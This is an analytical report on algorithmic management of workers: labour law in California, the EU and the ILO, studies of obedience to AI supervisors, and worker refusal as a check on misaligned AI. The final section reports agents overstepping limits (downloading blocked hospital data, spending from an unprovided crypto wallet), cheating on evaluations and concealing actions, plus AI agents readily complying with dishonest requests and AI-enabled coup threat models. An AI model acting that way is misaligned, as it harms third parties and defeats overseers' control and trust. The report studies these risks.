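On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated discipline that takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the nation in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it used the system and whom she can contact. If she asks, it must also describe her own data.

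Suppose a picker refuses to enter the aisle with the leaning rack and messages her supervisor. The software later recommends a written warning for 40 minutes of idle time. The human reviewer may check that recommendation against the same scanner log the software used. The log shows 40 idle minutes, so a reviewer in a hurry could confirm the warning without asking why she stopped.

The picker's best argument rests on another clause, which bars the employer from using the result if the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A log that leaves out her message about the rack is plainly incomplete. So the law helps her if the reviewer looks beyond the log, and she can make that more likely by sending the message to a person and keeping a copy.

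SB 947 does not require anyone to check an assignment before the software sends it. It forbids employers to use these systems to violate labour or safety law, which could apply to a route that a driver can complete only by breaking the rules. But if the software gives a picker worse shifts after they refuse a task and nobody calls it discipline, the review rules probably don't apply.

They probably don't apply to most app-based drivers either. The bill's scope narrowed in the legislature. An April analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) described limits on both deactivations and dismissals, and in June a legal commentary on Mondaq still described the bill as covering both employees and contractors. The enacted rules on human review protect only employees and mention only discipline and termination. The word "deactivation" still appears in a clause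 on the burden of proof, apparently left over from an earlier version. A driver could try to use that clause, but if Proposition 22 makes her a contractor, she would first have to show that the law covers her.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a weak deterrent for a large warehouse operator unless many employees are affected. Courts can also award damages and lawyers' fees. A union's collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

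### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's directive covers the people whom SB 947 mostly leaves out. It presumes that someone who works through an app is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the directive also allows only a human to suspend or dismiss a worker, and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. A human must also make any other decision that harms a worker as badly, which might include ranking her so low that she gets hardly any work.

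A worker can also ask for an explanation and a review of an automated decision, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. That could change the driver's choice in the flooded road example. If she could count on having her account back in two weeks, refusing would cost her $68 instead of $158. Since $68 is less than the $100 risk of accepting, she would refuse. But she would still accept the delivery if she expected the reviewer to approve whatever the software had done.

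The directive gives platform workers no general right to decline tasks without penalty, but it forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A courier could argue that a platform breaks this rule if it lowers her score for avoiding a flood, but the rule covers only workers with an employment relationship.

Most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 to implement the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten more had finished their consultations or published plans. Unions also warn that some governments intend to weaken existing labour law, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. A directive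 generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't rely on the directive alone to sue the platform for her account back.

Workers have some protection even before their country implements the directive. The Netherlands hadn't yet done so in August 2026, when Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, as Simet and Bacciarelli report. A fine that large gives a company a strong reason to have people decide deactivations, but much less reason to change how its software ranks drivers who still have accounts.

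### Explanation and review under Convention 193

The ILO's treaty on platform work gives workers a right to leave imminent danger and has three articles on automated systems. Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers before they start whether automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about their work, and how far this affects their conditions and access to work. Article 14 requires governments to ensure that platforms use these systems responsibly, in line with basic labour rights such as the freedom to organise and a safe workplace.

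Article 15 entitles a worker to a written explanation, on request, of any significant decision that harms her working arrangements and access to work. It entitles her to a review only if the decision withholds pay she is owed, suspends or deactivates her account, or ends her engagement. A courier who gets half as many offers after refusing a dangerous delivery can therefore ask why, but if the platform replies that her acceptance rate fell, the treaty doesn't entitle her to a review of the decision to send her fewer offers.

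The explanation would still give her written evidence that the refusal caused the loss. But the treaty requires only "appropriate human involvement", which is so vague that governments could require much less than the EU's rule that a person must make the decision. The treaty binds no country until it comes into force.

It also doesn't cover warehouse workers. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that workers under similar automated control get different safeguards depending on whether they work through a platform or for a conventional organisation. A platform courier and a warehouse picker might both lose work because a program recorded a refusal as idleness, but only the courier could use Article 15.

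### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission has been preparing the Quality Jobs Act, which could narrow this gap. Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, lists algorithmic management among the Act's five priority areas, along with subcontracting and health and safety, but notes that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to give every worker a right to independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems, and keep employers responsible for software they buy from others.

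Unions and employers want different laws. According to the building workers' federation EFBWW, about 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters on 1 December 2026 to demand limits on subcontracting and shared liability along the chain of contractors. Such rules would matter to a van driver whose dispatcher can't change the client's route planner. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand*, Lilliehöök, an adviser at the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, writes that the confederation wants the Commission to concentrate on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labour market models. The request isn't only about avoiding rules, because Sweden's unions and employers settle much of this by collective agreement.

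The Commission hadn't published the act by early December. It was due on 15 December, according to Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), and unions were already asking for a rewrite. After publication, the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same speed, a picker in Poland would get her new rights at the end of 2031, or later if her government missed the deadline, as 23 of the 27 did this time.

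## How people respond to orders from machines

Two warehouse pickers with the same savings and legal rights might respond differently to a bad order if one hears it from a supervisor and the other reads it on a scanner. If people find it easier to refuse a machine, they will carry out fewer bad orders when software gives them. Researchers have compared responses to human and machine orders in laboratories, online and in a working warehouse. Some found less obedience to machines, and some found no difference. In the warehouse, people worked faster when they thought an algorithm was assigning their tasks.

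### Unethical instructions

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than when they came from a human one, including in the fourth experiment, which used financial incentives.

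The first experiment suggested that participants followed the AI supervisor less partly because they saw less mind in it. Psychologists use the term "perceived mind" for how far people believe that someone or something can think and feel. To vary how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, the researchers compared two AI supervisors in the second experiment and two human ones in the third. The gap between human and AI supervisors also varied with participants' age and with how readily they generally comply without arguing.

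People may judge a machine's orders more critically, but they also seem to follow its good advice less. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports five experiments in which people were less likely to act on ethical recommendations when an AI supervisor made them. The researchers attribute this to people worrying less about what the AI would think of them, which they call lower evaluation apprehension. Participants complied more when the AI seemed more human.

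Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people give both good and bad moral instructions less weight when they come from an AI supervisor rather than a human one. A clerk might be quicker to ignore an AI's instruction to falsify a timesheet, but also its instruction to correct one.

### A pointless rule

The gap disappeared when the instruction was harmless. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) recruited 977 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until they pressed a stop button, and they kept whatever was left.

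The researchers gave participants a rule to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds. Participants earned $2 if they stopped at once, but at most 80 cents if they followed the rule. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that another Prolific user had.

In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. Each group had about 490 people, which gives a margin of error on the difference of roughly six percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a large gap but not a small one. Whether the rule setter was human or AI, participants who felt closer to it were more willing to comply when they thought other people complied or expected compliance.

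The human in this experiment was a stranger with no power over anyone, so the result doesn't show that people obey ChatGPT as readily as they obey a boss. Participants may have followed the rule just because it was in the instructions. In earlier experiments with the same task, about 58% followed a rule set by the experimenter and 55% followed one from another Prolific user, which also suggests that the source of the rule matters little in this task.

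### Robots in charge

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland have tested robots that supervise people in person. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) gave participants the dull job of changing the extensions of computer files. Either a human or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them, and urged them on if they seemed reluctant, for instance if they paused for more than ten seconds. 75% of participants obeyed the human, compared with 63% for the robot.

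People also worked more slowly for the robot. They changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human, and SWPS University reports average times per file of 82 seconds for the robot and 23 for the human. A few people who had almost stopped probably raised the robot average, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take over five hours. People resisted the robot partly by working slowly, which a manager could easily mistake for tiredness.

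The task comes from an earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba, which found a much wider gap between obedience to a robot and to a human. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that a small, childlike robot got 46% of participants to rename files for 80 minutes, even after they had said they wanted to quit. A human experimenter kept 86% going. Nearly half the participants obeyed the robot even though it had no power to punish them.

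The Polish group also ran a version of Stanley Milgram's experiments from the 1960s, in which an authority figure ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), a professor gave the orders to 20 people and a robot gave them to another 20. The person supposedly receiving the shocks was an actor. To limit participants' distress, the researchers used a shock generator that had only ten buttons and stopped at 150 volts.

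Of the 20 participants who took orders from a professor, 18 pressed every button, as did 18 of the 20 who took orders from a robot. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

This is good evidence that many people will follow a robot's order to hurt someone, but poor evidence that they obey robots and humans equally. If 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The researchers would have needed about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point gap like the one in the file-renaming study.

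The short version of the experiment may also end before most people would refuse anyone. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) again found that 36 of 40 people (90%) pressed all ten buttons in the standard condition. If nearly everyone presses all ten, a weaker authority could get the same result as a stronger one.

The participants also presumably knew that a university had put the robot there. Some may have been obeying the researchers, much as a warehouse picker who follows her scanner's instructions is obeying her employer.

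### Fairness in an Alibaba warehouse

Few of these participants had a working relationship with whoever gave the orders. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied people doing their ordinary jobs during a 15-day experiment at an Alibaba warehouse. Half the pickers scanned a barcode to get their next list of items, which appeared to come from an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who appeared to decide who did what. The same rule actually assigned the lists in both groups.

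The pickers rated the apparently algorithmic process as fairer by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, enough to move someone with an average opinion into about the top sixth of the group. They also picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. These effects lasted beyond the first day, so they weren't just due to novelty.

The experiment covered only 50 workers, though they completed nearly 4,500 lists, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. A second field experiment with different workers gave similar results. The pickers earned an hourly wage, so the faster ones weren't working for a per-item bonus. The gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness.

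The most likely explanation is that a person who hands out work can have favourites. A picker who gets three heavy lists in a row from a colleague may suspect a grudge, but may put the same lists down to chance if they come from a scanner. Before the experiment, pickers had taken a printed list from a pile on a table, so the human distributor was new to them as well. The result may reflect distrust of the distributor as much as trust in the algorithm.

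In the experiment, the workers' opinion of the process changed even though the assignments were no fairer. A picker who believes that an algorithm is impartial may be slower to object if it gives her more than her share of heavy lists. However, nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to refuse a bad assignment.

### Lower pay from an AI manager

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this reluctance to object. The researchers hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned a bonus of zero, 20 or 50 cents.

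Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules designed by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers felt no less fairly treated and stayed about as motivated. A second AI manager, trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents. Its workers thought it less fair, and their motivation fell.

Dong and colleagues think people react less emotionally to a poor rating from a machine. When a human manager rated players, their sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own estimate of their skill. It depended much less on this when the first AI rated them.

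Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The first AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, and 61% of players had described themselves as intermediate beforehand. It saved money mostly by hardly ever rating people above their own estimate, and it wasn't detectably more likely than the human managers to rate them below it. A player who called herself intermediate and got 20 cents had no reason to feel cheated, because she didn't know that a human manager might have paid her 50 cents.

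Players couldn't talk to each other, so they couldn't discover the difference by comparing pay. Warehouse workers and couriers often can compare pay, so they might have complained sooner.

### Software that people presume is right

Interviews give a better idea of what happens after the software has been in place for months. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. For five of them, the system acted as a manager, meaning they were expected to do what it said by default. These five were two crew members at a multinational chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst.

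These workers described the system's output as presumed correct, so that only departing from it needed an explanation. The recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

A person who objects to the software's recommendation is at a disadvantage even if nobody threatens her. She has to make an argument to her colleagues, while someone who goes along with it can stay silent. Someone who goes along can also say that she followed the system if the recommendation turns out badly, an excuse that isn't available to a person who made her own choice.

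However, people who presumed the software was right didn't always obey it. One crew member said that someone came in to check whether staff were following the system and nagged them when they weren't. Staff would then follow it for a while before going back to doing things their own way. The supply chain analyst complained that a person who ignores the output "breaks everything for everyone else."

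The crew member also wondered why one colleague was always at the bar and whether the software put her there because she was faster, but he couldn't find out. No single shift would have given him grounds to refuse, because he objected to a pattern over several weeks. He also missed the contact he used to have with managers and other workers, and he might once have raised his objection with them.

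Lee and colleagues recruited these five people partly through university mailing lists, and a sample this small can't show how common any of this is. But their accounts are a useful corrective to the experiments, because the crew followed the system for a while and then drifted back to their own habits, which a single laboratory session can't reveal. Packers and shop buyers also override software often enough to affect their employers' costs, so a presumption that the software is right has limits.

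### When people and AI agents are told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and AI agents would cheat on someone else's behalf. The experiments show who complies with a dishonest request, but they don't show how people treat an AI boss because humans gave the orders in both cases.

In the main experiment, a participant called the principal wrote an instruction telling an agent how to report ten die rolls, and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned the principal 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

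The human agents were paid to obey. Each received four instructions, one of which was chosen at random for payment, and earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted on that instruction. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so an agent who reported honestly when the principal wanted ten sixes gave up 40 cents if that instruction was chosen.

Nearly all human and machine agents complied with honest requests, but machines complied far more often with requests for full cheating. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42% of humans complied with these requests in one task, compared with 93% of machine agents. In a second task, agents had to report income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and 26% of humans and 61% of machine agents complied with requests to declare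 no income.

When the researchers gave humans the instructions written for machines, and machines the instructions written for humans, many humans still refused and the machines still complied. The difference in compliance therefore didn't come from how people wrote to machines.

The 93% figure comes from a November 2023 version of GPT-4. In January 2025 the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4 and three models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the others with 98%. The best remedy was a sentence at the end of the request that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty were much less effective, except with GPT-4.

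Companies have since replaced all these models, and newer tests measure somewhat different things. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined more recent models, including Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4. Their compliance with a rule collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption, or when the board had ordered cost cuts. Agents resisted a manager much better if their initial instructions included an "anti-adversarial mandate".

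A human employee might well accept a manager's exemption too, and sometimes should, because managers can often waive a company's own rules. The test result is more worrying if the rule protects someone outside the company. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), an AI agent was more likely to comply with another agent's unsafe request if it had the lower status. Neither paper repeats the die-roll task, so the 93% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for today's models. But the newer results suggest that whether an AI agent refuses still depends heavily on who is asking and how its instructions are worded.

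Köbis and colleagues also found that people were less honest when they could delegate to a machine without telling it to lie. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, a manager who tells a route planner to maximize deliveries never has to tell a driver to skip his break.

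### Why the results differ

The table sets out the experiments that compared human and machine authority over people.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Response to a human | Response to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues | Follow unethical instructions | Followed more | Followed less |
| Xu and colleagues | Follow ethical advice | Followed more | Followed less |
| Maj and colleagues | Rename files | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |
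| Grzyb and colleagues | Give apparent electric shocks | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
| Suri and colleagues | Wait, and lose money by waiting | 63.9% obeyed | 64.3% obeyed |
| Bai and colleagues | Pick orders in a warehouse | Slower, seen as less fair | 16–18% more efficient, seen as fairer |

People don't always resist machines when the order is unethical and accept them when it's routine. The results from Lanz and colleagues and from the Alibaba warehouse fit that pattern, but two others don't. People obeyed the robot less than a human even when the task was renaming files, which is routine work. When the order was to give someone electric shocks, which is plainly unethical, they obeyed the robot as much as the professor.

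A better explanation may be that machines exert less social pressure than people do. A human supervisor who asks for something dubious, or who urges a bored person to carry on, can make it embarrassing to say no. The results on evaluation apprehension suggest that people care less about disappointing a machine. In the coins task, nobody was watching or urging participants on, so a human rule setter had no such advantage. In the warehouse, being human probably worked against the distributor, because pickers could suspect favouritism.

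The shock experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, but it was so small that it could easily have missed a real gap. The studies also differ in country, task and kind of machine, from a talking robot in a Polish laboratory to a barcode scanner in a Chinese warehouse. Any of these differences might account for some of the pattern.

Repeated use could make people more or less obedient. The coins task lasted 20 seconds and each participant did it once, so nobody could learn whether ChatGPT's rules were worth following. A driver who has used a route planner for a year knows where it goes wrong and may ignore it there, but she may also have stopped checking it everywhere else.

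### Refusing when it costs a living

None of these experiments tested what people do when refusing could cost them their income. In the coins task, breaking the rule earned participants up to $1.20. In the die-roll task, refusing to cheat cost them at most 40 cents. Participants who stopped giving shocks could go home. In the Minecraft experiment, pay depended on the manager's ratings, but the players never received an order they had reason to refuse.

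By contrast, the driver at the flooded road in the earlier example stood to lose $158 on average by refusing an $8 delivery, mostly because she might lose her account. That penalty could easily outweigh any extra freedom she feels to refuse a machine, since she can fear losing her account without feeling any social pressure to obey an app. Human dispatchers can also threaten a driver's job, as one did during the tornado warning, but they may relent when they hear that the driver is frightened.

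The experiments also told participants whether a human or a machine was in charge, which workers don't always know. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* examined 303 tasks posted on RentAHuman, the site where AI agents hire people, and found that 300 listed the client as human, including every task posted through the site's software interfaces. A worker who would refuse a dubious request from an AI can't act on that preference if the site lists the client as human.

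A better experiment would hire people for several weeks of real online work and tell them truthfully whether a person or an AI was assigning it. The supervisor would later ask for something plainly wrong, such as a fake customer review, which the researchers would never publish. Some workers would risk losing a day's pay by refusing, and others would risk nothing. Researchers could compare the effect of the penalty with the effect of having an AI supervisor.

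Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers threaten a participant's ability to pay rent, just as none would now allow Milgram's full range of shocks. Delivery companies may already have more realistic evidence. A firm that moves its drivers from human dispatchers to software, one depot at a time, could count how many unsafe or unlawful jobs drivers refuse before and after each move. It would also have to record their reasons, which most dispatch software doesn't collect.

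## Refusal as a safeguard against misaligned AI

A courier who turns down a dangerous delivery mostly protects herself. Refusals might also protect everybody else, if an AI system tried to do serious harm and needed people to carry out part of it. This hope rests on five premises:

1. AI systems sometimes pursue ends that nobody authorised.
2. Many harmful ends still need human hands.
3. Workers can recognise tasks that serve such ends.
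4. They can afford to refuse.
5. Their refusals stop the task.

All five have to hold at once. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding in a particular case, refusal would prevent the harm only about a third of the time.

### What AI agents did without permission

The evidence that AI systems do things nobody authorised became much stronger in 2026. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misalignment. In September, Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covered the first reports under the new disclosure framework. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that the page described 19 incidents by mid-October. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed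 them.

In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning, but the model carried on. In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to complete a task, having reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found out about this in September.

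Fortune (2026) described another case, in which OpenAI's agents turned a wiki site into a message board and shared tips for cheating on their evaluations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have rewarded such behaviour. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model anyway, which makes the model more likely to cheat again.

These incidents support a slightly different premise from the one in the list. People had set the research task and the test but hadn't authorised the models' methods. An agent that cuts corners on a legitimate task would probably give workers instructions that also look legitimate, except for one step, such as logging in with a colleague's password. That could make the wrong easier to spot, because a worker only has to know the rule that the step breaks.

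We also can't tell from nineteen incidents how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish and its agents did an unknown number of tasks without trouble. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a separate log, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which includes 25 cases where an agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and took some step to avoid detection or conceal what it had done.

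The hospital and wallet cases don't fit the rest of the argument well, because no worker had anything to refuse. The models downloaded the data and spent the money themselves. Even the grader for the hospital task was another AI model, and it marked some of the responses correct.

### Why abuses of power have needed many people

The idea that serious harm requires many people's cooperation comes from politics. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, which Anthropic calls a "natural check".

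*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes two ways in which security forces can check a government. A government can't treat its police and army, or the people they come from, too badly, because the security forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

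Automation could remove this check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a leader would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate if he could replace them with AI systems loyal to him. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues also think governments will find AI attractive partly because, if they can control it, it won't challenge their authority out of personal conviction. A delivery company could prefer AI to couriers for the same reason. Each time a courier refuses a task, the company has another reason to automate the job, so refusals may help to weaken the safeguard that couriers provide.

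One reply is that automation will be uneven, and people will still be climbing stairs and repairing pipes long after software has taken over the paperwork. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, people will keep more of these jobs for longer. But nobody can count on a stall, and the OpenAI incidents show that some harmful acts already don't require people to carry them out.

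Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate grab for power, even if Anthropic makes the request, and to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a grab has traditionally needed. This is a reasonable aim, but it replaces a check that comes from people's independence with one that depends on training. In the experiments on cheating, AI agents complied with dishonest requests far more often than people did.

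### What workers can see and what they can afford

A courier or an image labeller often sees only a fragment of a plan, and that fragment may look harmless, whereas a soldier outside a parliament can see what he is about to do.

If a misaligned AI splits a harmful job among 20 workers, the hope is that at least one of them will notice something wrong. Nineteen may see nothing odd, while the twentieth sees the label on a chemical drum or a dead person's name on an invoice. The safeguard then depends on whether she can do more than decline the task, because if she only declines, someone else will do it.

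The worker also has to be able to refuse without losing too much. The driver at the flooded road couldn't, even though her own safety was at stake. But employers and lawmakers determine most of what a worker loses by refusing, and some union contracts already reduce that loss to almost nothing.

Refusal capacity is workers' real ability to recognise a bad assignment, refuse it and bear the consequences. A simple measure of it is the probability that a worker who receives a harmful task refuses it. If she recognises half of such tasks and refuses four-fifths of those she recognises, the probability is 40%. To reach 90%, she would have to recognise about 95% of harmful tasks and refuse about 95% of those.

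### Passing the task to someone else

Even a 90% chance of refusal gives little protection if the software simply asks another worker. Suppose a harmful task needs one person, the software offers it to up to 20 workers in turn, and each decides independently. The task fails only if all 20 refuse, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%. Somebody therefore does it with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

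If each worker independently refuses a task 90% of the time, offering it to seven workers makes it more likely than not that someone accepts. To keep that chance below 5% with 20 workers, each would have to refuse about 99.7% of the time. Even if 99% of people would refuse, offering the task to 300 of them would lead to at least one acceptance about 95% of the time.

In July 1942, a German police battalion received orders to murder the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and its commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. According to Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992), about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted the offer at the start, and others dropped out during the shootings. The rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people. The men who refused were right to keep themselves out of a murder, but their refusal didn't stop it.

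An employer can make reassignment less dangerous by telling the next worker why the last one refused, as Ontario requires while an inspector is investigating. If the first worker refuses with probability 0.9, as before, but hearing her reason raises that probability to 0.99 for everyone after her, the chance that somebody does the task falls from 88% to 26%.

The software could also hold a task after three refusals until a person checks it. In the original example, only 27% of harmful tasks would then be done without a check. The rule would have to count only refusals with a stated reason, because three couriers may easily decline the same delivery over low pay.

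### Letting any worker halt the task

The same formula works in the workers' favour when a task needs many people and any one of them can stop it. If a harmful task needs 20 workers and each has only a 10% chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one does is again 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Workers who each miss or tolerate nine harmful tasks out of ten can therefore still stop most of them as a group.

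False alarms add up in the same way. If each worker wrongly halts 1% of harmless tasks, a group of 20 halts about 18% of them (1 − 0.99^20).

Harmful tasks are presumably rare, so most halts would be mistakes. Suppose one task in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 tasks, the workers would stop about nine of the ten harmful ones and interrupt about 1,800 harmless ones, or roughly 200 false alarms for each harmful task stopped. If every check took ten minutes and left all 20 people idle, they would lose nearly 700 hours of labour for each harmful task they stopped. Losing that much time would be well worth it to prevent a death, but clearly not to prevent a late parcel.

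Requiring a second worker to object removes most false alarms but also lets more harmful tasks through. The table compares the two rules and shows what happens if the company automates 15 of the 20 jobs.

| Who can halt the task | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 workers | 88% | 18% |
| Any two of 20 workers, together | 61% | 2% |
| Any one of the 5 workers left after automation | 41% | 5% |

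The last row suggests that automation can weaken this safeguard long before it replaces every worker. Even if the five remaining workers are as alert and brave as before, it is less likely that at least one of them will object.

### When workers think alike

These figures all assume that workers choose independently, which is unrealistic because workers on the same job read the same instructions, hear the same rumours and fear the same penalties.

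Suppose all workers recognize the same one in ten harmful tasks as wrong and see no problem with the rest. Each worker still objects to 10% of harmful tasks, but 20 workers together now stop only 10% of them, because the other 19 notice exactly what the first one noticed.

Agreement among workers has the opposite effect when they can only refuse for themselves. If everyone recognises and refuses the same 90% of harmful tasks, reassigning a refused task to another worker won't get it done, so only 10% of harmful tasks are completed. In the middle column of the next table, all 20 workers make the same choice half the time and choose independently the other half.

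| Situation | Independent choices | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task offered to up to 20, each refuses 90%: harmful task gets done | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| Task needs 20, each halts 10%: harmful task stops | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| Task needs 20, each wrongly halts 1%: harmless task stops | 18% | 10% | 1% |

An employer that wanted refusals to work well would therefore share warnings with everyone a task might pass to. It would also want people with different backgrounds to be able to halt a task, since a new recruit, a veteran and a contractor from another firm are less likely to miss the same problem than three friends who trained together.

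Copies of one AI model probably come close to the fully shared column. Anthropic says Claude's choices are more like policies than individual decisions, and that its errors can repeat across many conversations. If 20 copies replaced 20 workers, a harmful task that fooled one would probably fool the rest. But if the model recognised the harm and refused, passing the task to another copy wouldn't help the manager.

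### Stop-work authority in oil and gas

Many oil and gas workers already have stop-work authority, which lets them halt a task for everyone, not just themselves. *Stop Work Authority*, by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest US trade association, instructs workers to stop if they think conditions or behaviour are unsafe. The United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide for the union's local branches, reports that the API has also maintained, without offering evidence, that every worker in the industry has this authority.

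American safety law gives workers only limited authority to refuse or stop unsafe work. A crane operator on a construction site may refuse a load until a qualified person has decided that it's safe. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend shutting down a dangerous process, and the operator in charge may shut it down without asking management. Otherwise, this authority depends on company policy or a union contract.

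The contracts address the two premises that reassignment and penalties threaten most. At a refinery in Delaware City, neither the person who stops work nor anyone else affected loses pay, even if the hazard turns out not to exist. The union also recommends that managers settle the safety problem before assigning the job to other willing workers. In the example with 20 workers, the first refusal would then lead to a check instead of a second offer. When the union and the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs disagree about a hazard, the dispute goes straight to an arbitrator, and the worker stays off that job in the meantime.

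The authority can work well. *Sounding off to stop the hurt* (2016), a US Labor Department blog post by Routh, describes a superintendent whose crew was about to weld at a plant in West Texas when they smelled gas leaking three or four feet away. The plant's staff laid a wet blanket over the leak and declared the area safe, but the superintendent refused to let his six-person crew work there. He later received public recognition for refusing. However, he was in charge of the crew, and a labourer in his first week might have found it much harder to contradict the plant's staff.

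Policies are a poor guide to how often people stop work. The United Steelworkers report that there are few American studies of the subject, and that workers in many places are extremely reluctant to stop a job, especially when doing so would shut down a large unit. Their reasons include fear of dismissal, pressure from colleagues and a belief that managers should decide. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, adds that people hesitate when they are new to a job or a crew.

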